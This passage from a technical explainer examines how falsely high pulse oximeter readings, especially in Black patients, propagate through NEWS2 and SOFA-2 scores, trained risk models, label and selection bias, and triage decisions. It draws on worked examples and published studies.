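If an oximeter reads a point or two too high in one group, a model's output may change a lot, a little or not at all. The size of the change depends on how the model turns readings into risk, and on whether the error also affects the outcome that the model learns to predict and the choice of which patients to test.

### Writing the error as a formula

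A reading has three parts:

reading = true value + the group's measurement bias + noise

For oxygen saturation, the true value is SaO2 and the reading is SpO2. Noise is random scatter that averages zero, and precision measures its size. Suppose the oximeter's measurement bias is zero in group A and +2 percentage points in group B. A patient in group B with a true saturation of 91% and noise of −0.5 points gets a reading of 92.5%.

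Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019) use a slightly more general formula in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*:

reading = ψ + θ × true value + noise

Here ψ is a constant shift, and θ stretches or compresses the scale. A θ below 1 describes an oximeter whose error grows as oxygen falls. In the earlier example, a true 5-point drop showed up as 3.5 points, so θ is 3.5/5 = 0.7.

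### A points score

Suppose a patient on room air has a breathing rate of 22, a true oxygen saturation of 91% and otherwise normal vital signs. NEWS2 should give 2 points for breathing and 3 for oxygen, and the total of 5 triggers an urgent review. If the oximeter shows 92%, oxygen scores only 2 points, the total is 4 and the patient stays on routine ward care. The Royal College of Physicians' *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017) also calls for an urgent ward review when any single vital sign scores 3, whatever the total, so the wrong reading removes that trigger too.

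The effect of an error depends on where the patient is within a band. These are the oxygen points on Scale 1, using the bands in the Royal College of Physicians' *The NEWS scoring system* (2017):

| True saturation | Correct points | Points if the reading is 1 too high | Points if the reading is 2 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 91% | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 92% | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 93% | 2 | 1 | 1 |
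| 94% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 95% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 96% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Between 90% and 96%, an error of 1 percentage point lowers the score by one point at three saturations, and an error of 2 does so at six. Below 90% and above 96%, neither error changes the score. Losing a point changes the response only if it takes the total below 5 or 7, or reduces an individual score of 3. Most errors therefore don't change the response, but a few prevent an urgent review.

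Scale 2 is used for patients whom too much oxygen can harm, and on it a falsely high reading can add a point. A patient on extra oxygen with a true saturation of 92% should get 0 points for saturation, but a reading of 93% gives 1. Staff might then turn the oxygen down when they should leave it alone.

### A trained model

Logistic regression works with odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A risk of 20% has odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The model adds up its inputs to get the natural logarithm of the odds:

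log-odds = intercept + slope × SpO2 + (the other inputs)

If a reading is too high by d, the log-odds change by slope × d. Suppose the slope is −0.2 per percentage point. A reading that is 2 points too high lowers the log-odds by 0.4, which multiplies the odds by 0.67. A patient whose true risk is 20% then gets a predicted risk of 14.4%. If the hospital's alert threshold is 15%, that patient does not trigger an alert.

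Developers usually train a prediction model on ordinary hospital readings rather than error-free ones, which lets the model correct some of the measurement error. If the oximeter reads 2 points high in everyone, patients with a reading of 93% will have the outcomes expected at a true saturation of 91%. The fitted intercept adjusts for the difference, so the predictions are correct.

With two groups, one intercept can absorb only the average error. Suppose again that the oximeter reads 2 points high in group B and is accurate in group A. These are the approximate predictions for patients whose true risk is 20%, from a model that doesn't know which group they belong to:

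| Share of group B in the training data | Predicted risk, group A | Predicted risk, group B |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 21.0% | 15.1% |
| 50% | 23.4% | 17.0% |
| 85% | 26.0% | 19.1% |

The model is most accurate for whichever group supplied most of the data. In every row, the average prediction across all patients is about right, so a developer who checked only overall calibration (whether predicted risks match how often the outcome happens) would find nothing wrong.

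The error would also be hard to detect from the AUC. When Luijken and colleagues added a constant to every reading in simulated new patients, the model overestimated their risk but its AUC stayed the same. If only group B's readings are shifted, the AUC across all patients falls slightly, because patients in group B rank below equally ill patients in group A.

A single decision tree behaves more like NEWS2. At a split such as "SpO2 below 93?", a small error either has no effect or sends the patient down a different branch. Random forests and XGBoost combine many trees with different splits, so their predictions change more gradually.

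### When readings scatter more in one group

Noise has a different effect from a constant shift. Some low readings come from patients whose oxygen is fine, so a low reading is weaker evidence of danger than a low true value. Training responds by flattening the slope. The fitted slope is the true slope multiplied by the reliability ratio:

reliability ratio = variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of noise)

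This is exact in linear regression and roughly right in logistic regression.

Suppose true saturation averages 95% in both groups, with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the oximeter has no measurement bias. Its errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 points in group A and 3 points in group B. The reliability ratio is then 9/(9 + 2.25) = 0.80 in group A and 9/(9 + 9) = 0.50 in group B. For a reading of 85%, which is 10 points below average, the best estimate of true saturation is 87% in group A and 90% in group B. A single model trained on equal numbers of patients from each group has a slope of 0.62 and estimates 88.8%, which is too high for group A and too low for group B.

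The model therefore gives too much weight to low readings in group B, but it also misses more cases in that group. Suppose it raises an alert when its estimate is below 90%, which corresponds to a reading below about 86.9%. Among patients with a true saturation of 85%, it misses 11% in group A and 27% in group B, because readings that are too high by about 1.9 points or more are more common in group B.

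An error that grows as oxygen falls compresses the oximeter's readings, which makes the best slope steeper, while noise makes it flatter. In group B, if the reading drops only 0.7 points for each point of true saturation (θ = 0.7), each point on the oximeter stands for more than a point of true saturation before noise is taken into account. With a precision of 1.5 points in both groups, the best slope is then 0.95 in group B and 0.80 in group A. Without good data on both the noise and the compression, we can't say which group needs the steeper slope.

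Noise can also depend on the outcome. Patients in shock have weak pulses, so their readings may scatter more than those of patients who recover. In one of Luijken and colleagues' simulations, the new readings were less precise in patients who went on to have the outcome, and the AUC fell from 0.71 to 0.66.

Even equal noise can produce unequal errors, as Khani and Liang (2019) proved for linear regression in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*. A flattened slope pulls every estimate toward the overall average, which matters if the groups have different true averages:

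gap in average error = (1 − reliability ratio) × true slope × difference in true averages

Suppose true saturation averages 96% in group A and 94% in group B, the groups are the same size, and the reliability ratio for all patients together is 0.80. The model's estimates will average 95.8% in group A and 94.2% in group B. This makes the sicker group look 0.2 points healthier than it is and the healthier group 0.2 points sicker, so the model understates the difference between them by 0.4 points. More data won't remove this error, because the proof already assumes unlimited data.

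Khani and Liang also added noise to real, non-medical data on school students, law students and US communities. The noise widened the gap in errors where the groups differed, but not among the law students, whose groups were similar. Their theory covers only noise that averages zero, so in oximetry this effect would be in addition to any difference in measurement bias.

Researchers found that including each person's group as a model input removes the gap in average error between groups. But two people with the same true value then get different predictions because they belong to different groups.

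### What helps a model compensate

In simulations by Luijken and colleagues, prediction models worked as well on new patients as on the original ones when the measurement error was the same in both groups. They concluded that error makes predicted risks wrong overall only when it differs between the groups. A hospital might therefore get acceptable predictions from an imperfect oximeter if developers trained the model on readings from the same type of device.

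The mix of patients also has to be similar to the mix in the training data for the model's average prediction to stay accurate. When the true risk is 20%, the model trained with 15% of its patients from group B predicts 15.1% for patients in group B and 21.0% for other patients. In a hospital where half the patients are from group B, those predictions average about 18%, so the model underestimates risk overall even though the oximeters are the same.

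A model can also rely less on a doubtful reading if it has other evidence. Take a model that estimates true saturation from an oximeter with a precision of 1.5 points, where true saturation has a standard deviation of 3. It gives the reading a weight of 0.80, so a 2-point bias shifts its estimate by 1.6 points. These are the effects of adding a second, independent source of information about the patient's oxygen:

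| Inputs | Weight on the oximeter | Shift from a 2-point bias |
|---|---|---|
| Oximeter only | 0.80 | 1.6 points |
| Oximeter and a rough clue (precision 3 points) | 0.67 | 1.3 points |
| Oximeter and a fresh blood gas (precision 0.5 points) | 0.10 | 0.2 points |

Breathing rate might be a rough clue to a patient's true oxygen level, because patients who are short of oxygen often breathe faster, but it removes only a small part of the error. A recent blood gas test removes nearly all of it, but most ward patients don't have one. Other inputs may also contain a little information about race, which lets the model correct slightly more of the error.

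### When the oximeter also supplies the right answers

Training can correct for a biased oximeter reading only if the outcome is measured without the oximeter. Deaths are, so death records can reveal that a reading of 93% is more dangerous than it looks. If developers compute the outcome from SpO2, the data contain nothing that would expose the error. *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (Coots, Linn and colleagues, 2024) treats this error, called "label bias", as a separate problem from unequal error rates.

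Suppose two models predict a patient's oxygen saturation an hour ahead, when the true value will be 89% but the oximeter will show 91%. The first model predicts 89% and the second predicts 91%. A developer who checks them against the oximeter will find a 2-point error in the first and none in the second, and will therefore choose the second, even though its prediction is 2 points too high.

He, Yuan and colleagues (2022) faced this problem in *Contactless Oxygen Monitoring with Gated Transformer*. Their system detects a sleeping person's breathing from reflected radio waves, and a neural network estimates blood oxygen from the breathing. They trained the network on sleep studies, treating pulse oximeter readings as the correct answers. In tests on radio recordings from 32 people, the network's average error was 1.3 percentage points, again measured against an oximeter.

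Skin color doesn't affect radio waves or breathing signals the way it affects light. Oximeter readings in the data were higher on average in Black people than in White people, while the network's estimates differed less between the two groups. He et al. conclude that their method "corrects or reduces this bias", but they had no blood gas values to check this against.

The groups' estimates could become more alike without becoming more accurate. If half the people in the training data had readings 2 points too high, and the network couldn't identify them from their breathing, it would learn to estimate 1 point too high for everyone. The gap between the groups would vanish partly because the estimates for the other half got worse. A real difference in oxygen could also shrink, because the network's estimates had a correlation of only about 0.5 with the readings, and a model with such limited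 information tends to make estimates that are closer to the average.

### How the 2025 SOFA revision uses oximeter readings

Researchers often train models to predict the SOFA score, as Liao and Voldman did. The respiratory part of the score traditionally uses the ratio of PaO2, the pressure of oxygen in arterial blood, to FiO2, the fraction of oxygen in the air the patient breathes (0.21 for room air). A low ratio means the lungs are transferring oxygen poorly.

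SOFA-2, the 2025 revision, allows SpO2 as a substitute for PaO2. According to Ranzani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score*, staff should use it only when the PaO2 ratio is unavailable and SpO2 is below 98%. The two ratios have different cut-offs:

| Points | PaO2/FiO2 (mm Hg) | SpO2/FiO2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Above 300 | Above 300 |
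| 1 | 300 or less | 300 or less |
| 2 | 225 or less | 250 or less |
| 3 (with breathing support) | 150 or less | 200 or less |
| 4 (with breathing support) | 75 or less | 120 or less |

A small oximeter error can change a patient's points. A patient breathing 35% oxygen with a true saturation of 87% has a ratio of 87/0.35 = 249, which scores 2 points. If the oximeter reads 88%, the ratio is 251, which scores 1 point. But few patients will cross a cut-off this way, because an error of one percentage point moves this ratio by only about 3 and the bands are at least 50 wide.

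The error could have a larger effect by changing how much oxygen staff give. Suppose a patient on 30% oxygen has a true saturation of 89% and an oximeter reading of 92%. The ratio is 307, worth 0 points. If the oximeter had shown 89%, staff might have raised the oxygen to 40% to bring the reading up to 92%. The ratio would then have been 230, worth 2 points.

The 98% limit could also cause a sudden change in the score. A patient getting high-flow oxygen at 50% with a reading of 97% has a ratio of 194, which scores 3 points. At a reading of 98%, staff can't use the ratio. If there is no blood gas either, the value is missing, and the general rule is to score missing values on the first day as 0. In practice, staff would probably take a blood gas from such a patient or turn the oxygen down, but software that calculates scores from old records can't do either.

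Oximeter error probably had little influence on the design of SOFA-2. Ranzani and colleagues required each database to include the PaO2 ratio, and they tested the score against deaths in intensive care. The risk is greater when hospitals use the score. Lobo, Roepke and colleagues (2025), in *Using the SOFA 2.0 score*, expect hospitals to calculate it automatically from electronic records, which contain many oximeter readings but often lack blood gases.

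Errors in SOFA scores can change what a model learns. *SOFA-2 represents meaningful progress* (Hincapié-Osorno, Jaimes and Bouma, 2026) notes that the current definition of sepsis requires an infection and a SOFA score of at least 2. If an infected patient has exactly 2 points and a falsely high oximeter reading lowers the score by one point, the patient no longer counts as having sepsis. A model trained to detect sepsis would learn from that record that such patients don't have it.

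Excluding SpO2 from the score could be worse than using an inaccurate reading. *Prognostic Accuracy of SpO2-based Respiratory Sequential Organ Failure Assessment* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes the conventional practice of assuming that a missing PaO2 is normal. A patient without a blood gas then gets 0 respiratory points, even if the oximeter reads 80%. An oximeter reading that is 2 percentage points too high is usually more informative than this assumption.

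### Cases that never enter the records

Clinicians order blood gases mostly when they suspect a problem. This is an example of selective measurement, which *Non-Invariance in Nested Prediction Models under Selective Predictor Availability* (2026) defines as recording a value for reasons that depend on the patient or the disease, rather than on chance alone. If a falsely normal reading removes the suspicion, the patient gets no blood gas and the case never enters the records.

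Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients each include 100 with low oxygen. The oximeter gives a low reading in 80 of those patients in group A and 60 in group B. Staff take a blood gas from everyone with a low reading and from one in ten of the rest:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with low oxygen | 100 | 100 |
| Found after a low reading | 80 | 60 |
| Found by other blood gases | 2 | 4 |
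| Cases in the records | 82 | 64 |
| Recall of the oximeter, according to the records | 98% | 94% |
| Actual recall of the oximeter | 80% | 60% |

Low oxygen is equally common in the two groups, but the records make it look less common in group B. The oximeter also looks nearly as good in group B as in group A, because most of the cases it missed are missing from the records. A model trained and tested on these records would miss the same kinds of cases, and its developers would have no sign of the problem.

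The usual ways of filling in missing values can make this worse. SOFA-2 scoring repeats the last value when one is missing after the first day, because "nonmeasurement suggests stability". This is sensible if staff have accurate information, but a patient may also go untested because the oximeter is wrong. Ranzani and colleagues tried other ways of handling these later gaps and found no meaningful change in the results, but they looked at all patients together.

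*Potential source of bias in AI models* (Pradhan, Haug, Abu Hussein and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which 49 of 107 risk prediction tools based on electronic records did not account for missing data.

Their own study looked at tests for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen and that doctors use to diagnose septic shock. Among 15,601 patients with sepsis in MIMIC, Black patients had 19% higher odds than White patients of getting a lactate test on the first day, after adjustment for illness and other factors. If half of comparable White patients got the test, about 54% of Black patients would. The number of later tests was similar across racial groups. These results don't support the idea that Black patients simply get fewer tests.

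But the study included only intensive care patients who already met the definition of sepsis, which depends on the SOFA score. It would have left out any patient whom a false reading kept out of intensive care or below the SOFA cut-off. The study is good evidence that Black patients with recognized sepsis in this Boston hospital were not tested less for lactate, but it provides little evidence about patients whose illness staff failed to recognize.

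Some models also use the number or timing of tests as an input, because frequent testing suggests that staff are worried. A high reading that reassures staff can therefore lower the predicted risk twice, once directly and again because staff order fewer tests.

### Why better oximeters can upset an old model

A model trained on readings from one device learns how that device's readings relate to outcomes. Suppose a hospital's oximeters read 2 points high in group B, and the hospital replaces them with accurate ones. Readings in group A stay the same and readings in group B fall by 2 points. Equally ill patients in the two groups now get the same predicted risk, which is the group A figure in the earlier table of predictions.

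If 15% of the training patients were from group B, the model now predicts a risk of 21.0% for both groups, close to the true risk of 20%. The new oximeters have removed most of the error for group B, whose predicted risk used to be 15.1%. If 85% of the training patients were from group B, both groups again get the same prediction, but at 26.0% it overestimates their risk and is less accurate for group B than the earlier 19.1%. The hospital will have more false alarms.

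The problem is greatest for a model that had fully corrected the old error. If developers had included each patient's group as an input, the model would have predicted 20% for both groups. With the new oximeters, it would still correct for an error that no longer exists and predict 27.2% for group B.

Switching to a more precise oximeter can miscalibrate a model even if neither device has any measurement bias. In the example of unequal scatter, a model trained on readings with a precision of 3 points learns a slope of 0.50 and estimates a true saturation of 90% from a reading of 85%. If the new device has a precision of 1.5 points, the best estimate from the same reading is 87%, so the old model's estimate is 3 points too high.

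Luijken and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of a model with one input. When the new readings were more precise than the old ones, the AUC rose from 0.66 to 0.75, but the predicted risks were much too close to the average. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would see the improvement but miss the error in the predicted risks. The effect was smaller in models with a second input that hadn't changed.

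A model trained on the eICU records from 2014 and 2015 may receive readings from different oximeters in the first hospital that uses it, even if no hospital has replaced its equipment. *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity* lists such differences between development and use as one reason that models perform poorly in practice.

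Testing a model in another hospital may not show how measurement error affects its predictions, because the patients, the devices and the staff's habits all change at once. *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (2026) argues that a model may work on new patients without working under new measurement practices, and that developers should test both. To test a model across different oximeters, developers would need to know which device took each reading, but hospital databases rarely record this.

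## Models fed oximeter readings compared with models fed blood gas values

The most direct way to test whether an oximeter's error affects a model's predictions is to build the same model twice and change only the oxygen value. In *Evaluating the Impact of Pulse Oximetry Bias in Machine Learning*, Martins, Matos and colleagues (2024) did this with intensive care records, using oximeter readings (SpO2) in one version of each model and blood gas values (SaO2) in the other. Among patients whose oximeter read at least 3 points too high, the SpO2 version identified fewer of those who later died. The effect on Black patients as a group was smaller and much less certain.

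### How the experiment worked

The data came from *BOLD*, a public dataset that Matos and colleagues built from eICU and two versions of MIMIC. It has 49,099 pairs of SpO2 and SaO2 values taken within five minutes of each other, one pair per hospital admission. Martins and colleagues added the later pairs from each admission, then dropped patients whose records lacked an outcome or part of the SOFA score. This left 163,396 pairs from 34,252 patients, of whom 76% were White and 10% Black.

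The models predicted whether a patient would die in the hospital, whether they would have any respiratory SOFA points in the next 24 hours, and whether their total SOFA score would rise by at least 2. Besides the oxygen value, the models received age, sex, other illnesses, the other vital signs, blood tests and the previous day's SOFA scores. The researchers trained each model on nine-tenths of the data and used it to make predictions for the rest, repeating this ten times.

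Martins gives the full results of the same experiment in a thesis at the University of Porto. The figures below are for XGBoost, which generally did slightly better than logistic regression. A random forest fitted its training data perfectly but identified only about 11% of the deaths in the test data.

### Results by size of error

Martins and colleagues grouped the pairs by the difference between SpO2 and SaO2. In each cell, the first figure is the recall of the model given SaO2 and the second is the recall of the model given SpO2:

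| Oximeter reading | Death in hospital | Any respiratory SOFA points | SOFA rise of 2 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 3 points too low | 64.9% → 71.4% | 64.1% → 79.6% | 62.8% → 74.0% |
| Up to 3 points too low | 56.9% → 58.4% | 64.1% → 72.2% | 60.4% → 65.3% |
| Less than 3 points too high | 55.3% → 55.1% | 61.9% → 62.5% | 63.6% → 63.7% |
| 3 or more points too high | 62.7% → 58.7% | 75.9% → 66.0% | 68.9% → 61.9% |

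In the bottom row, the SpO2 model missed 4 more of every 100 deaths than the SaO2 model, and 10 more of every 100 cases of respiratory failure as measured by SOFA. Using SpO2 instead of SaO2 also lowered recall in patients with hidden hypoxemia, which this study defined as an SaO2 below 88% with an SpO2 of 88% or more. In that group, recall fell from 72.2% to 66.3% for death and from 80.7% to 70.0% for a SOFA rise.

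Recall barely changed when the oximeter read slightly too high, as we would expect if the model had learned to allow for the average error. *Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry Cannot Be Fixed With Race-Based Correction* reports an average error of 1.7 points across all patients, which falls within the range where recall barely changed. The model makes mistakes mostly when the oximeter's error for a patient is far from that average.

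The AUC hardly changed. For death, it went from 0.728 to 0.726 across all pairs, and from 0.738 to 0.731 where the oximeter read 3 or more points too high. This fits the earlier examples, in which a shift in one direction lowered recall but barely affected the ranking. Accuracy, the share of all predictions that are correct, rose slightly, from 69.4% to 70.1%. Most patients survive, so the false alarms the SpO2 model avoided outnumbered the additional deaths it missed. A hospital that compared the two models by accuracy would therefore choose the SpO2 model for these patients, even though it misses more deaths.

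### Why this result was almost guaranteed

Grouping patients by the size of the error shows that a model responds to its oxygen input, but it shows little about race. For example, a patient with a true saturation of 92% might have an oximeter reading of 96% at noon and 88% an hour later because of random scatter. The SpO2 model will probably predict a lower risk than the SaO2 model at noon and a higher one an hour later. The noon measurements go into the bottom row of the table, where recall falls, and the later ones go into the top row, where it rises.

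An oximeter with no measurement bias in any racial group would therefore produce much the same pattern. The gains and losses also largely cancel out. Across all patients, recall for death was 58.1% with SaO2 and 57.7% with SpO2, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The experiment still shows that the oxygen value matters even when a model has many other inputs. These models had more than 20 others, and a large error in the oxygen value changed which patients they flagged.

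### Results by race

The comparison by race is closer to the question at issue. These are the recall figures for Black and White patients:

| Outcome | Black patients, SaO2 → SpO2 | White patients, SaO2 → SpO2 | Extra loss for Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 54.9% → 53.3% | 57.7% → 57.8% | 1.7 points |
| Any respiratory SOFA points | 67.2% → 65.2% | 66.0% → 66.0% | 2.0 points |
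| SOFA rise of 2 or more | 66.4% → 65.3% | 64.2% → 64.2% | 1.1 points |

Switching from blood gas values to oximeter readings lowered recall for Black patients on every outcome and left it essentially unchanged for White patients. This fits the second premise, but the evidence is weak. For death, the 95% confidence interval for the change in Black patients' recall runs from a gain of 0.5 points to a loss of 3.8 points.

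Martins and colleagues write that the differences for Black patients were not statistically significant. That is true of recall for death and for a SOFA rise, but the thesis lists a P value below 0.01 for the fall in respiratory SOFA recall. This one result is not strong evidence, because five racial groups, three outcomes and four performance measures make 60 tests for XGBoost alone. About three of those would reach P < 0.05 by chance if SpO2 and SaO2 were equally useful.

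Some of the other significant results are hard to interpret. Recall for a SOFA rise fell from 62.4% to 57.7% in Asian patients. *Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry Cannot Be Fixed With Race-Based Correction* found nearly the same average error in Asian patients (2.5 points) as in Black patients (2.6), so a real effect is plausible, but there were only 605 Asian patients. Recall for death also fell by 3 points among patients whose race was "other or unknown", a category that doesn't correspond to a particular skin tone.

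The researchers tested each group separately. A stronger analysis would test whether the loss was larger in Black patients than in White patients, which is the difference shown in the last column of the table.

### Why the effect by race is weak when the effect by error is clear

Large oximeter errors change the model's predictions, but they are only slightly more common in Black patients than in White patients. In this study, 3.8% of Black patients and 2.8% of White patients had hidden hypoxemia. Among those patients, recall for death was about 6 points lower when the model used SpO2 instead of blood gas values. One extra case per 100 Black patients would therefore lower recall for the whole group by only about 0.06 points.

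Other data also show how much the errors overlap. A review by Al-Halawani and colleagues gives figures from Burnett's study of surgical patients, and *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children* reports on 1,061 children. The last column is an estimate that assumes the errors follow a bell curve:

| Patients | Average error (points) | Scatter (points) | Share reading 3 or more points too high |
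|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical, White | −0.2 | 6.3 | 31% |
| Surgical, Black | +0.6 | 9.1 | 40% |
| Children, White | +3.5 | 5.0 | 54% |
| Children, Black | +4.3 | 5.0 | 60% |

In both studies, the average oximeter error differs by 0.8 points between Black and White children, while the scatter in individual errors is at least 5 points. If we picked one Black child and one White child at random, the oximeter would read further above the true value in the Black child only about 55% of the time.

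Suppose recall for death falls by 4 points when the oximeter reads 3 or more points too high, as in the experiment, and doesn't change otherwise. If an extra 6 to 9% of a group's patients had such errors, the group's recall would fall by 0.3 to 0.4 points. The confidence interval for Black patients was more than 4 points wide, so the study had little chance of detecting an effect that small.

The losses in Black patients were larger than this rough calculation suggests. Chance could explain the difference, but the calculation also ignores smaller errors, which can matter for patients close to the alert level. In addition, three-quarters of the patients were White, so the SpO2 model would have learned to adjust mostly for the typical error in White patients.

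A small average loss in performance can also hide serious harm to a few patients. If the model's recall is 6 points lower in patients with hidden hypoxemia, those patients suffer most of the harm, whatever their race, and a somewhat larger share of Black patients than of other patients have hidden hypoxemia.

### Limits of the comparison

Martins and colleagues describe the SaO2 model as belonging to a "perfect world" without oximeter bias, but replacing SpO2 with SaO2 also removes the oximeter's random scatter, so we can't tell whether the bias or the scatter caused a loss of recall. A third model could help if it received SpO2 with each racial group's average error subtracted, which would leave the scatter in place. If its recall in Black patients matched that of the SaO2 model, the measurement bias would be the likely cause.

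SaO2 can be wrong too, and SpO2 and SaO2 pairs that disagree widely probably include more badly timed or wrongly drawn blood samples than other pairs do. In patients with hidden hypoxemia, the SpO2 model had a higher AUC than the SaO2 model for respiratory SOFA (0.775 against 0.761) and for a SOFA rise (0.754 against 0.739). This suggests that the blood gas may not always be closer to the truth, though restricting the comparison to patients with low SaO2 may also have made SaO2 less informative.

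The experiment probably understates the problem on ordinary wards because all its patients had at least one blood gas. Both models received the previous day's respiratory SOFA score, which traditionally comes from blood gases, so even the SpO2 model had some information from a test that most ward patients don't get. The respiratory outcome may bias the comparison in the other direction, because it can come from the same type of blood sample as SaO2, which would favor the SaO2 model.

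The P values are probably too small. Martins and colleagues compared the results of the ten rounds with a paired t-test, which assumes the rounds are independent, but any two rounds share eight-ninths of their training data. They also counted pairs of readings instead of patients, so someone with 50 blood gases counted 50 times. Patients who died seem to have contributed more pairs each than survivors, since they made up only about 18% of the patients but accounted for 24% of the pairs.

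Readings from the same patient might also have been in both the training and the test data. The paper says this did not happen, but the thesis names a standard way of splitting data that doesn't by itself keep a patient's readings together. The random forest's results are somewhat reassuring. It had memorized its training data, so if many of the same patients had also been in the test data, it should have predicted their deaths very well. Its AUC for death dropped from 1.00 on the training data to 0.73 on the test data.

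### The same test with thermometers

The thesis repeats the experiment with forehead thermometers. One version of each model received a forehead temperature, and the other received a temperature taken from the mouth, esophagus or rectum within an hour of the forehead reading. Few differences between the versions were statistically significant, either by race or by size of error.

This is weak evidence that thermometer error is harmless. The study had only 2,662 pairs from 1,328 patients, 116 of them Black. A normal forehead reading hid a fever in 8 of the 116 Black patients (6.9%) and in 37 of 955 White patients (3.9%). Eight patients are far too few to show whether a model misses more deaths when the fever is missing from its input. XGBoost also fitted the small training set perfectly, which suggests that it had partly memorized the patients, and such a model is poorly suited to measuring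 the effect of one input.

### Oxygen readings without the oxygen supply

The models in these experiments received the amount of oxygen each patient was breathing only indirectly, through the SOFA score. This matters because a saturation of 94% is much more worrying in someone on 60% oxygen than in someone on room air. *Detecting Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry*, a conference poster by Jacobsen, McNamara and colleagues from the University of Virginia, argues that leaving out the oxygen supply can also hide racial bias.

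Staff usually adjust a patient's oxygen until the oximeter shows a target value. Suppose two equally ill patients both need to reach 94%. The oximeter is accurate for patient A, who needs 40% oxygen to get there. It reads 2 points too high for patient B, who reaches the target on 35%:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| SpO2 | 94% | 94% |
| True saturation | 94% | 92% |
| Oxygen breathed | 40% | 35% |
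| SpO2 divided by the oxygen fraction | 235 | 269 |

The two SpO2 readings are identical, but the ratio makes patient B's lungs look healthier than patient A's. Jacobsen and colleagues used a related measure, an estimate of the PaO2/FiO2 ratio, in 1,100 hospital stays for Covid-19 between March 2020 and February 2021. SpO2 readings differed little between Black patients and other patients, but the estimated ratio differed much more. At the same estimated ratio, Black patients were more likely to die or move to intensive care within 24 hours.

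This is what we would expect if oximeters read too high in Black patients, but unlike the blood gas comparison, it does not isolate measurement error. The estimated ratio depends on the oximeter reading, and other illnesses could also give Black patients worse outcomes at the same true oxygen level.

Jacobsen and colleagues suggest using the estimated ratio in prediction models to support fairer care. It is probably a better predictor than SpO2 alone, which largely failed to predict outcomes in their data. But the ratio can also carry more of the oximeter's error into a model's predictions. If Black patients do worse than others at the same ratio, a model that relies on it without further correction will underestimate their risk.

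### Early warning scores and sepsis models

Hospitals can audit a warning score or sepsis model by comparing its recall in different racial groups. This shows whether it performs unequally but doesn't show why. The recall figures from the blood gas experiment illustrate how an audit could mislead:

| Outcome | White recall minus Black recall, with SpO2 | The same gap with SaO2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 4.5 points | 2.8 points |
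| Any respiratory SOFA points | 0.8 points | −1.2 points |
| SOFA rise of 2 or more | −1.1 points | −2.2 points |

For death, the SpO2 model had a racial gap of 4.5 points. Most of that gap remained when the model used blood gas values, so replacing the oximeters would not have removed it, but an auditor who saw only the SpO2 model might blame the oximeter. For a SOFA rise, recall in Black patients was about a point higher with SaO2 than with SpO2. An auditor might still conclude that the oximeter did these patients no harm, because the SpO2 model worked slightly better in them. These differences are small and uncertain, but they show that an audit by race can either exaggerate the effect of measurement error or miss it.

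The choice of oxygen value also made little difference to broader fairness measures. For predictions of death, the largest gap between any two racial groups in the share of cases flagged averaged 12.7 percentage points with SaO2 and 12.9 with SpO2. Some of this gap is noise from the smaller groups, and some may reflect real differences in risk.

A hospital could apply the blood gas comparison to NEWS2 without training a model, because the score's points are fixed. It would calculate each patient's score once with SpO2 and once with SaO2, then count how many patients who later deteriorated reached 5 points only with SaO2. Doing this separately for each skin tone group would measure the oximeter's contribution directly. For a sepsis model, if SpO2 contributed to the SOFA score that defines sepsis, the hospital would have to recalculate the outcome from blood gases as well as replace the input.

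The main obstacle to comparing the two kinds of model is a lack of suitable patients. Warning scores are mostly for ordinary wards, where staff rarely order blood gases and do so mainly for patients they are already worried about. A comparison limited to those patients would leave out many of the people a warning score is meant to find.

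## Triage and treatment decisions that rest on oximeter readings

A falsely high oximeter reading can harm a patient only if it changes what someone does. Even a small error can change a decision because many decisions depend on a cut-off, such as the 94% in England's advice to Covid patients at home or the 91% that triggers an urgent review on NEWS2. In the US, guidelines based the use of two Covid drugs on a saturation of about 94%.

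### Who goes into the hospital

The best evidence that an oximeter reading alone can change whether a patient is admitted comes from a trial that did not study race. In *Effect of Oximetry on Hospitalization in Bronchiolitis*, Schuh, Freedman and colleagues (2014) studied 213 infants with a common lung infection in a Toronto emergency department. They randomly assigned about half to an oximeter that displayed the true reading and the rest to one that displayed 3 percentage points more. The doctors didn't know which oximeters read high.

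Within 72 hours, 41% of the infants whose oximeters displayed true readings were admitted to hospital or received more than six hours of active hospital care, compared with 25% of those whose displayed readings had been raised. The difference was 16 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 28.4). The displayed readings affected doctors' decisions even though the doctors could examine the infants.

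The infants who went home don't seem to have been harmed. Unscheduled return visits were no more common in the group with raised readings (14% against 21%), and NEJM Journal Watch reports that no child needed intensive care. The trial therefore supports the third premise, that decisions change, but not the fourth, that patients are worse off. But it was too small to rule out rare harm, and all the infants had mild to moderate illness and a true saturation of at least 88%.

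Three points is also more than the usual gap between racial groups. If the effect were proportional, a 1-point gap would lower admissions by about 5 percentage points (plausible range 1 to 9).

A study of adults in Northern California arrived at a similar figure by a different route. Sudat and colleagues, in *Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximeter Device Inaccuracy and Estimated Clinical Impact* (2023), found that oximeters at the Sutter Health system overestimated oxygen by 1 point more in Black patients than in White patients. They then used the records of 8,735 adults who came to an emergency department with Covid to estimate how that error would affect care. As UCSF's *Pulse oximeters don't work as well on darker skin* explains, the comparison is with the treatment that Black patients could have expected if the readings had been accurate:

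| Decision | Estimated effect of the oximeter error |
|---|---|
| Admission to the hospital | 3.1 percentage points less likely |
| Dexamethasone, a steroid | 3.1 percentage points less likely, and 37 minutes later |
| Extra oxygen | 4.5 percentage points less likely, and 4.6 hours later |

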